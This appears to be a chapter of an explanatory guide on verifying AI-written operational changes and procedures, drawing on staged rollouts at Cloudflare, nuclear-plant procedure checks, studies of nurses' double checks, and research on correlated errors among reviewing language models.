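Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, that it had finished this work. It had built Snapstone, a system that packages changes to settings, releases them gradually and can reverse them automatically. Servers that receive settings they can't read now keep the last working version where possible. Cloudflare says the November change would now affect no more than a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault. This is the company's own prediction, but it is believable because the November change caused obvious errors.

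An outage during the work shows why gradual release isn't enough without automatic measurement. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on the network. A bug made it select all 4,306 blocks, and it began deleting them one after another. It had withdrawn about 1,100, or 25%, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

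At about 22 blocks a minute, the program would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all, and this slow pace spared most customers. An automatic stop after five minutes would have limited the damage to about 110 blocks. Cloudflare planned to add a stop that triggers when changes happen too fast or too broadly.

Stopping the program also didn't restore what it had deleted. Full recovery took more than four hours longer, partly because about 300 blocks had lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. A quick rollback needs a saved copy of the earlier state, which Cloudflare was still building at the time.

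### How many users a bad change reaches

Suppose a company serves a million users through 100 equally busy locations. An engineer follows an AI assistant's advice and releases a setting that cuts off every user it reaches. If the setting goes to every location at once, all one million users lose service within seconds, and engineers take 25 minutes to find and reverse the setting.

In a staged rollout, the setting goes to one location first, then to 10, 50 and 100, with ten minutes between stages. Monitoring software detects the failure after four minutes and reverses the change within another minute. Only the 10,000 users at the first location lose service, for five minutes.

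This depends on what the alarm measures. Suppose it goes off only when more than 2% of all users have errors. The first stage affects 1%, so the rollout reaches ten locations before the alarm goes off. The first 10,000 users then lose service for 15 minutes and another 90,000 lose it for five.

| Rollout | Users cut off | Total minutes lost by users |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere at once | 1,000,000 | 25,000,000 |
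| In stages, with each stage measured separately | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| In stages, with only the overall error rate measured | 100,000 | 600,000 |

A staged rollout catches a fault only if the fault affects the measurements. If the Lisbon filter let guests reach the booking servers, no error rate would rise, and the change would pass every stage. A faulty backup route would also pass unless the main route failed during the rollout. Batfish can find both faults before the rollout if it is given the right questions. Staged rollout can catch faults that Batfish misses because its model is wrong, so it makes sense to use the two together.

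Some changes also have to be deployed in pairs or groups. For example, two neighbouring routers may need matching settings to exchange routes, so changing only one can break a connection that would work if both changed together.

The main drawback is delay. In this example, a correct change takes 30 minutes to reach everyone instead of a few seconds, which is acceptable for routine work but may be too slow in an emergency. Cloudflare's December outage began with an urgent change to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in popular web software. A company could shorten the waits for such changes to a minute or two. With two-minute waits, the faulty setting in the example would reach 50 locations before the alarm went off after four minutes, but half of the users would still be unaffected.

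## Checking operating procedures

An operating procedure is a list of steps that a person carries out in order, often on equipment that can't easily return to its earlier state. Even if each step is correct by itself, the procedure can do harm, for example because two steps are in the wrong order. Nuclear plants have long checked written procedures before anyone uses them, and their methods suit AI-written procedures well.

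### Verification and validation

Verification confirms that a procedure is technically correct and matches the plant, while validation confirms that operators can carry it out with the people, time and equipment they will actually have. A procedure can pass one check and fail the other. For example, an instruction to close a valve within two minutes may be technically correct, but operators can't follow it if they need five minutes to reach the valve.

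The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, published guidelines for emergency procedures in August 1982. The guidelines were meant to give operators directions for a broad range of accidents and multiple equipment failures, according to NRC's *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages*. The NRC also has applicants describe how they will verify and validate these procedures and how they will train operators to use them. The US Department of Energy (DOE) also uses the terms "verification" and "validation" for its own facilities. DOE's *CRAD, Verification and Validation of Facilities Procedures Assessment Plan* (2003) calls for specific directions that keep a facility within its design limits in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions.

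Plants commonly use three methods:

1. In a table-top review, people who know the plant compare the text with its drawings, manuals and operating limits. This mostly finds technical errors, such as a wrong pressure or a missing condition.
2. In a walk-through, an operator takes the procedure to the equipment and points to each valve, switch and gauge without operating anything. This finds wrong labels, controls that are out of reach and gauges that the operator can't see from the right place.
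3. In a simulator trial, a crew carries out the procedure on a simulated plant. This finds problems with timing and with how the steps affect one another.

The table-top review mainly verifies a procedure, the simulator trial mainly validates it, and the walk-through does some of both. An early NRC checklist describes the first two methods for emergency procedures. It rates each item by its probable effect on operators' performance, so that inspectors short of time can choose the most important ones.

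Having such a process doesn't guarantee good procedures. The NRC inspected emergency procedures at 29 plants and reported in 1989 that many problems remained. Most came from weaknesses in how the plants wrote and checked the procedures and trained people to use them.

### A pump procedure with three faults

Suppose a chemical plant has two cooling-water pumps. Pump A is running but needs repair, so a supervisor asks an AI assistant how to switch to pump B. The assistant writes:

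1. Open V-12, the inlet valve of pump B.
2. Stop pump A.
3. Start pump B.
4. Check that the cooling-water flow is at least 90% of normal.
5. Close V-11, the outlet valve of pump A.

At the table-top review, an engineer compares these steps with the manufacturer's manual. Pump B has a small oil pump that must run for ten minutes before the main pump starts, or the bearings will wear out. The draft doesn't mention this, so she adds it as a precondition. She also compares the valve numbers with the plant's drawing, and they match.

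During the walk-through, an operator finds that the inlet valve is tagged V-21. V-12 is the drain valve of a nearby tank. Someone swapped the digits on the drawing years ago, and the assistant and the engineer both relied on that drawing. Anyone who followed the draft would have drained the tank and started pump B with no water.

In the simulator, the crew stops pump A and starts pump B as quickly as possible. Pump B takes 15 seconds to reach full flow, but the plant's automatic protection shuts down the reactor after five seconds of low flow. The crew has to start pump B and wait for full flow before stopping pump A.

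| Fault | Table-top review | Walk-through | Simulator trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition (oil pump) | Found in the manual | Probably missed, since nobody starts the pump | Missed, because the simulated bearings don't wear |
| Wrong valve label | Missed, because the drawing has the same mistake | Found on the valve's tag | Missed if the simulator uses the drawing's numbers |
| Steps in the wrong order | Possibly noticed, but the text gives no times | Missed, since nobody stops the pump | Found when the plant shuts down |

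An experienced reviewer might notice the wrong order in a table-top review, and a correct drawing would have exposed the wrong label there too. But relying on one method is risky because each uses different information. The table-top review depends on the documents, the simulator trial depends on a model of the plant, and only the walk-through uses the equipment itself.

The team also has to check its corrections. With the new order, both pumps run together for a while, so an engineer needs to confirm that the power supply and the pipes can handle both.

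Suppose the table-top review takes three people two hours, the walk-through takes two people an hour, and the simulator trial takes four people two hours. That is 16 hours of work per procedure. Checking 20 AI-written procedures a month would take 320 hours, or about two full-time employees. If only the five most dangerous procedures go to the simulator, the total falls to 200 hours. The walk-through takes only two of the 16 hours, so it is rarely worth skipping.

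The same methods work for computer systems. Before replacing a failed database server, an engineer can compare the steps with the manual and current settings, then open each server and menu in the procedure without changing anything. This takes a few minutes and finds invented menu items and servers that no longer exist. She can then rehearse the whole procedure on a test system under simulated normal traffic.

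### Language models in plant operation

An AI system can correctly diagnose a fault in a plant and still recommend the wrong action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a loss of cooling in a reactor, but whose recommendation could break a procedure, rely on a suspect flow measurement, exceed the model's authority or come too late.

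Their framework therefore evaluates the action separately from the diagnosis. The action has to pass checks on the completeness of its record, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, authority and procedure, and the predicted physical consequences. If it fails any one of them, it is rejected. A recommendation to wait, take another measurement or call someone with more authority can pass, which is sensible because a plausible list of steps is the wrong answer when the measurements are unreliable. The checks depend on rules that engineers write for each plant, and the first release covers only a reactor and a distillation column.

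*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several kinds of check on a simulated acetone plant. Each of the 20 scenarios had one or more faults, such as failed pumps or lost cooling. AI agents diagnosed the faults and proposed actions, which took effect if they passed the check. No human operators took part, but a company could apply the same checks to advice before an operator follows it.

Without any intervention, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With three of the four models, agents with a check reduced the number of stops to between five and eight, and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. The baseline had no agent at all, so much of the benefit may have come from the agents rather than the checks. In four scenarios, none of the single actions that the researchers evaluated could have prevented a stop, so five stops may be close to the best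 possible result.

The results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, are more informative about the checks. It had 13 stops with no check, seven with fixed rules about evidence, authority, procedures and limits, and 15 when a language model judged the actions instead. The increase from 13 to 15 could be chance, but the judge clearly didn't help this model. The judge may have rejected useful actions, and most faults stop the plant if nobody acts.

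Another check simulated each proposed action in advance. The simulator used the same equations as the plant, so its predictions were more accurate than a real plant's simulator's would be. The experiment measured plant stops and money rather than injuries, and the agents couldn't bypass the plant's 11 independent safety functions.

Software can do some of the simpler checks. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) describes checking that a valve on the plant diagram also exists in the instrument list and the 3D model. This would expose an invented valve, but V-12 would pass because it is a real valve in the wrong place. Catching that error requires information about which valve feeds which pump. *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes that searching text often misses such relationships, and proposes storing them as a network of connected equipment. Those connections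 would have to be recorded from the equipment itself, though, or the network would repeat the drawing's mistake.

Many existing procedures are not in a form that software can check. *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models*, by Kim, Ulrich and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, describes work on using language models to convert nuclear plant procedures. If the model drops a precondition, every later check will use the incomplete version, so somebody has to compare the converted procedure with the original.

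### Translating written rules into logic

Much of a table-top review consists of comparing a procedure with written rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how software can do some of this. AWS sells the method as Automated Reasoning checks. It uses an SMT solver, like the check on access policies, but the rules here start out in ordinary English and a language model has to translate them. The method works like this:

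1. A language model divides the rule document into passages and turns each one into variables and logical rules. Software then merges variables that have the same meaning.
2. People can inspect the rules, correct them and try them out on test questions. This step is optional.
3. When an AI system answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion, using the same variables.
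4. If the three translations have different meanings, the software doesn't approve the answer. Otherwise, the solver works out whether the conclusion must be true, must be false or could be either.

Suppose the chemical plant has the rule "Operators may stop pump A once pump B is ready." An assistant tells an operator, "Pump B has oil and water, so you can stop pump A." The premise is `oil_B ∧ water_B`, and the conclusion is `may_stop_A`.

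The engineer who wrote the rule meant that pump B should already be delivering at least 90% of normal flow, so the correct translation is `may_stop_A ↔ flow_B ≥ 90`, where ↔ means "exactly when". The solver finds a case in which pump B has oil and water but no flow, so the software doesn't approve the answer.

But the model that translates the rule might take "ready" to mean that the pump has oil and water. The rule then becomes `may_stop_A ↔ (oil_B ∧ water_B)`, and the solver accepts the dangerous answer. The three models in step 3 can't correct this, because they translate only the question and answer, and the solver uses the wrong rule in every case. Somebody who knows the plant has to check the translated rules in step 2.

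### How accurate Amazon's checks are

In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for the vendor, AWS, report "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that 99.4% of all decisions were not wrong approvals. A tool that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. Outsiders can't fully repeat the test because AWS hasn't published its additions to the dataset.

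The other results show more clearly how useful the tool is. It made 1,689 decisions about answers to questions on written policies, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. It approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), so its false alarm rate, as this report defines it, was about 85%. It also approved 10 of the 558 other answers (1.8%), which means 5.6% of the 179 answers it approved shouldn't have passed.

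At those rates, the tool would approve about 146 of the 980 correct instructions in the earlier monthly example, and probably none of the 20 wrong ones. Approval would be fairly strong evidence that an instruction is correct, but people would still have to review about 854 instructions, only about 15% fewer than without the tool. In the same test, a language model acting as judge approved more of the correct answers (32.4%) but also made three times as many wrong approvals.

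Reviewing the translated rules helps. In a test on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting them. This raised the number of correct answers the tool approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and lowered the number of wrong answers it approved from two to zero out of 18. With only 18 wrong answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 15%. About two-thirds of the test questions were also used in the correction work, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

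An and colleagues say that tables of numbers, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and implied times can cause translation errors. Operating procedures often contain several of these. Exceptions are also difficult to translate. The airline's policy denies refunds to passengers who miss a flight that operated, but a later passage allows refunds for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model translated both as rules without exceptions, so they contradicted each other. A plant's rule against stopping both cooling pumps could conflict with its emergency shutdown procedure in the same way.

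Other researchers look for errors in the translation itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes translating one requirement in several ways and using a solver to check whether the versions are equivalent. If "ready" meant oil and water in one version and full flow in another, the difference would prompt the engineer to define the word.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. If the two logical versions differ, at least one translation is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translations are right, because a model that misreads a word such as "ready" at the start may repeat the mistake throughout. They warn against using a translation in a safety-critical system, even if it passes this check, unless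 a qualified expert has independently reviewed it.

### What CISA asks of plant operators

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies from the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water. It covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Its firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they can give operators plausible but false information.

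For AI systems that only make recommendations, CISA suggests putting the recommendations through the plant's existing change management, its normal process for reviewing and approving changes. This is probably the most useful part for AI-written procedures, because the review applies even though a person carries out the steps. The guidance also asks companies to:

- train operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses;
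- test AI systems away from live equipment first;
- keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control;
- record the AI system's inputs and outputs, with an identity that is distinct from those of users and machines;
- find out how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real problems;
- have vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

All of this is voluntary, so companies have to set their own limits for safe operation, decide when an AI system is too unreliable to use, and choose how thoroughly to review an AI-written procedure. One plant might use all three of the nuclear industry's methods while another has a manager sign a form. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office computer systems rather than industrial equipment.

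It can also be hard to tell what counts as a safety decision. Suppose the pressure in a reactor is rising at night, and an operator asks a chatbot what to do. The operator makes the final choice, so the company could argue that the chatbot only provided information. But an operator who has two minutes and no better idea will probably do what the chatbot suggests, and no change-management process can review the steps in that time. Using the chatbot months earlier to draft an emergency procedure would be much safer, because staff would have time to compare the draft with the manuals, walk through it at the equipment and try it in the simulator.

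## Checks by a second person or a second model

After a harmful change, companies often start requiring a second person's approval, as AWS did with its mandatory peer review after the Kiro outage. How much this helps depends on what the second person does. The best measurements come from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a drug before one of them gives it.

### Two nurses and one dose

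In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the doctor's order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "This is 5 mg of morphine, can you check it?" and the second nurse confirms it.

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. Of those three, one linked double checking with much lower odds of an error, one found no significant link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

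In one of the good studies, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient while researchers planted two errors. All the pairs who had to double-check caught a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the other pairs. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. The difference for the dose could be chance, and the two groups gave different drugs, which makes the comparison less reliable. It makes sense that the wrong dose was harder to catch, because the drug's name is on the label and the dose has to be calculated. Koyama and colleagues also cover a British children's hospital where nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time but the dose calculation only 30% of the time.

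In 2016, researchers also measured double checking directly at a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. The researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so many errors were minor.

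| Hospital rule | Doses | Double-checked | Errors per 100 doses with a double check | Errors per 100 doses without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 3,563 | 93.5% | 72 | 71 |
| Double check optional | 1,577 | 26.4% | 29 | 37 |

Double checks made no detectable difference where the hospital required them. The hospital's policy also required the checks to be independent, but only 36 of the 3,563 were. Nearly all the others were primed, meaning, by the study's definition, that the first nurse gave away the answer to at least one step.

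The study can't show that priming made the checks useless. It had too few independent checks to measure their effect, and the range of uncertainty for the required checks includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. Errors were less common with the optional checks, though nearly all of those were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, so a primed check may help when somebody already has a doubt, which is rarely the case in a routine check of every dose.

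Later studies suggest why so many checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation, found that participants typically carried out one of the seven items in a double check. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study on children's wards, nurses primed each other because they saw no point in repeating a check on a familiar drug (one said of a dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today") and because they were short of people and time.

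*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that double checking isn't effective, but they concluded only that the evidence was insufficient. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, a reply from a medication-safety organisation, defends independent checks if hospitals use them selectively. That is reasonable, but the case for independence is based more on reasoning than on measured results.

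### The reviewer who has already read the answer

A colleague who reviews an AI assistant's instruction usually sees the command and the assistant's explanation together. The explanation primes her, as the nurse was primed, to look for signs that the command does what it is supposed to do. In the Lahore trials, doctors did worse after reading flawed recommendations, which is good reason to think that reading the answer first affects even trained people.

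How much a second reviewer adds depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses she repeats:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

The table applies this to 20 wrong instructions a month and two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors, as in the earlier example.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Share both miss | Wrong instructions that pass |
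|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% | 0.8 a month |
| 50% | 10% | 2 a month |
| 100% | 20% | 4 a month |

The second reviewer's overall miss rate is 20% in every row, so a company that tests its reviewers separately could think the first row describes them when the last one does. To find out, it has to give both reviewers the same planted errors, record each reviewer's verdicts before they talk, and count the errors that both missed.

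### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

A second AI model is cheaper than a colleague and always available. However, several measurements suggest that it may make the same mistakes as the first model, even if it comes from a different company.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Switching to better models may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

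Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. The formula is:

`n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)`

Here `k` is the number of models and `c` is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent models. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

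All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. A command that deletes the wrong files is a clearer mistake. But models also share errors on questions with clear answers, such as multiple-choice questions about law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

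Using a checker from a different model family seems to help somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that this was often more useful than having a model check itself, partly because models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the benefit of mixing families varied by dataset, so anyone relying on a second model would have to measure how much the two models' errors overlap on their own instructions.

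### How many errors a reviewing model finds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most relevant test for written instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, a third of them technical tutorials and the rest code and presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each. One review by Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. These two reviews together found 85, while two reviews by Claude found 64.

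The mixed pair did better, but neither model caught 65 of the errors (43%). If their misses had been independent, that share would have been about 36%. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed.

Some of the mixed pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from its being a different model. One review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as two by Claude, and the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The results also need some caution because a program matched the findings to the planted errors, and Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. On the tutorials, though, every review by a different model scored higher than every review by Claude. Tutorials are the texts most like AI-written procedures, so this is a modest reason to have a different model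 review such procedures.

More than two thirds of the reviewers' findings didn't match a planted error. Some of these may have been real defects. Others came from gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge, most often when it claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A model could wrongly flag a recently added command option for the same reason. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that asking a model to explain its verdict and propose fixes can make it criticise correct code more often.

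A reviewing model that is allowed to rewrite answers can also break a correct one. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 116 programming problems. A reviewer read each solution without running it and submitted a final version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
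| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

In the last row, the final version solved three problems that Claude had got wrong but failed 13 that Claude had solved. Review appears to have helped in the first row, though Claude scored slightly higher by solving the problems itself. A company with access to a better model should probably have it write the instruction instead of reviewing it. A second model should flag a suspected mistake without changing the command.

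A reviewer is also likely to find more errors when told what to look for. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in research papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary review request and 22.2% when told to cross-check particular things. Both models are old, so current models would probably find more. Still, "Check that this command affects only test servers" is likely to work better than "Review this command".

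### Giving the reviewer the goal instead of the answer

Suppose the hotel-booking site wants to save money by deleting backups of its test databases after 30 days. An engineer asks the AI assistant for a rule, and it proposes one that covers the whole `backups/` folder. That folder also holds backups of the live bookings database, which the company keeps for seven years. A colleague who reads "This rule deletes old test backups after 30 days" may check that the number is 30 and approve the rule.

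An independent check would go like this:

1. The engineer writes down the goal in one sentence: "Delete backups of test databases after 30 days." She leaves out the command and the assistant's explanation.
2. The reviewer gets that sentence and read-only access to the current settings and files.
3. He writes the change he expects. "One new rule, for `backups/test/` only. It deletes about 400 files tonight. Live backups stay as they are."
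4. He then opens the proposal, together with a list of the files it would delete, which comes from the storage service and not from the assistant.
5. If the two differ, nobody makes the change until they have found out why. The reviewer may be the one who is wrong.

The list contains 3,100 files, so the mistake is obvious. The reviewer didn't have to write the rule himself, so the check is fairly quick and he doesn't need to know the exact syntax.

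The second person has to avoid asking the same assistant what to expect. Otherwise he will probably get the same answer as the engineer, and the check will look independent in the records when it wasn't. The check also fails if the goal is wrong, or if both people rely on the same faulty information, like the plant drawing with the swapped valve number.

A second model can follow the same steps, and what information it has seems to matter at least as much as who made it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the sources were independent. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to facts. When a panel of models is likely to share a mistake, software sends the panel's approvals to be checked against sources. For the backup rule, a model that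 looks up the folder's contents is a better reviewer than three models that read the assistant's description of the folder.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for reviewing AI-written code against a human-written specification. It cites a company where this made developers adopt far more of the reviewer's suggestions. That shows developers liked the suggestions, but it doesn't show that the reviews caught more errors.

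### What NIST requires

Many organisations already have rules for approving changes. A widely used set is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. It sorts controls into starting sets for systems where a failure would do limited, serious or severe harm (low, moderate and high). Four parts apply here:

- CM-3, change control, applies to moderate and high systems. As STIGViewer's *Configuration Change Control* reproduces it, the organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposal, approves or rejects it with explicit consideration of the security and privacy impact, and keeps records.
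- CM-4, impact analysis, applies at all three levels. The supporting text on Open Security Architecture includes reading design documents and operating procedures to work out how a change might affect existing safeguards.
- CM-5, access restrictions, also applies at all three levels. According to STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, only qualified and authorised people may have access to initiate changes.
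- CM-5(4), dual authorisation, makes the organisation enforce approval by two people for changes that it selects. The list on myctrl.tools doesn't put it in any of the starting sets, so an organisation normally has to choose to add it.

This wording applies regardless of who drafted the change. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* also includes operating procedures, configuration settings and unscheduled changes in the control's scope. An organisation that follows CM-3 therefore can't skip the review just because a person typed the command, and it doesn't need a new rule for AI advice. An engineer who asked the assistant because she didn't know how to make the change may not count as "qualified" under CM-5.

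CM-3 requires a decision on a proposal but doesn't require the reviewer to form a view before reading it. Two managers could read the same AI-written explanation, approve the backup rule one after the other, and satisfy the requirement for dual authorisation. If the assistant also writes the impact analysis, it will probably repeat the claim that only test backups are affected.

### Which changes justify a second check

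In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double check. Across the hospital, that time came to about 133 hours a day and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year, but the required checks had no measurable benefit. An independent check of a technical change would probably take longer.

Suppose a check takes 15 minutes, costs $25 and catches 60% of the harmful changes. In the earlier example, 1,000 instructions a month led to four harmful changes, which caused an average of $10,000 in damage each. Checking every instruction would cost $25,000 a month and prevent $24,000 in damage, so it would cost slightly more than it saved.

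But some wrong instructions do much more damage than others. Suppose all 1,000 instructions are equally likely to be wrong. If wrong, 50 of them would do $100,000 of damage each, and the other 950 would do about $5,300 each.

| Instructions checked | Hours a month | Cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 most dangerous | 12.5 | $1,250 | $12,000 |
| The other 950 | 237.5 | $23,750 | $12,000 |

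The company should have a person check the riskier changes and leave the rest to software. It can judge the risk by how many people or systems a change affects and how hard the change is to undo.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches few | Restarting one test server: no second check | Deleting one customer's bookings: a quick check by someone who knows the data |
| Reaches many | Changing a cache setting in every region: staged rollout, with a second check if that isn't possible | Deleting the live backups, or opening a folder to 4,000 people: always an independent check |

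This rule of thumb has not been tested. The count should come from the system, because an assistant that misclassifies its rule as affecting only test backups will also describe the change as small. Opening access to a folder belongs in the right-hand column. An administrator can close it again in seconds, but people may already have copied the files.

Hospital evidence on selective checking is thin. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, recommend requiring double checks mainly in higher-risk situations. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found instead that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check weren't reliably different from those that checked every drug, which would be strange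 if checking were the cause. The errors were also self-reported, so units that look harder for mistakes may report more of them.

The evidence on overloaded reviewers is stronger, though it also concerns nurses. In the 14 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses skipped double checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded rooms, or had no second nurse available. They were also more likely to skip a check that seemed unnecessary. Reminders and training with feedback improved compliance in some studies, but a nurse can comply by signing a form without doing the check. An engineer with 40 approvals waiting can likewise click through them without reviewing them.

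Even with a short queue, a reviewer will find it hard to stay alert if real mistakes are rare. With 50 checks a month and a 0.4% chance that each change is harmful, the reviewer would come across a real mistake about once every five months. Planting one harmless wrong proposal in the queue each month would give the reviewer something to find and let the company see how many errors the check misses.
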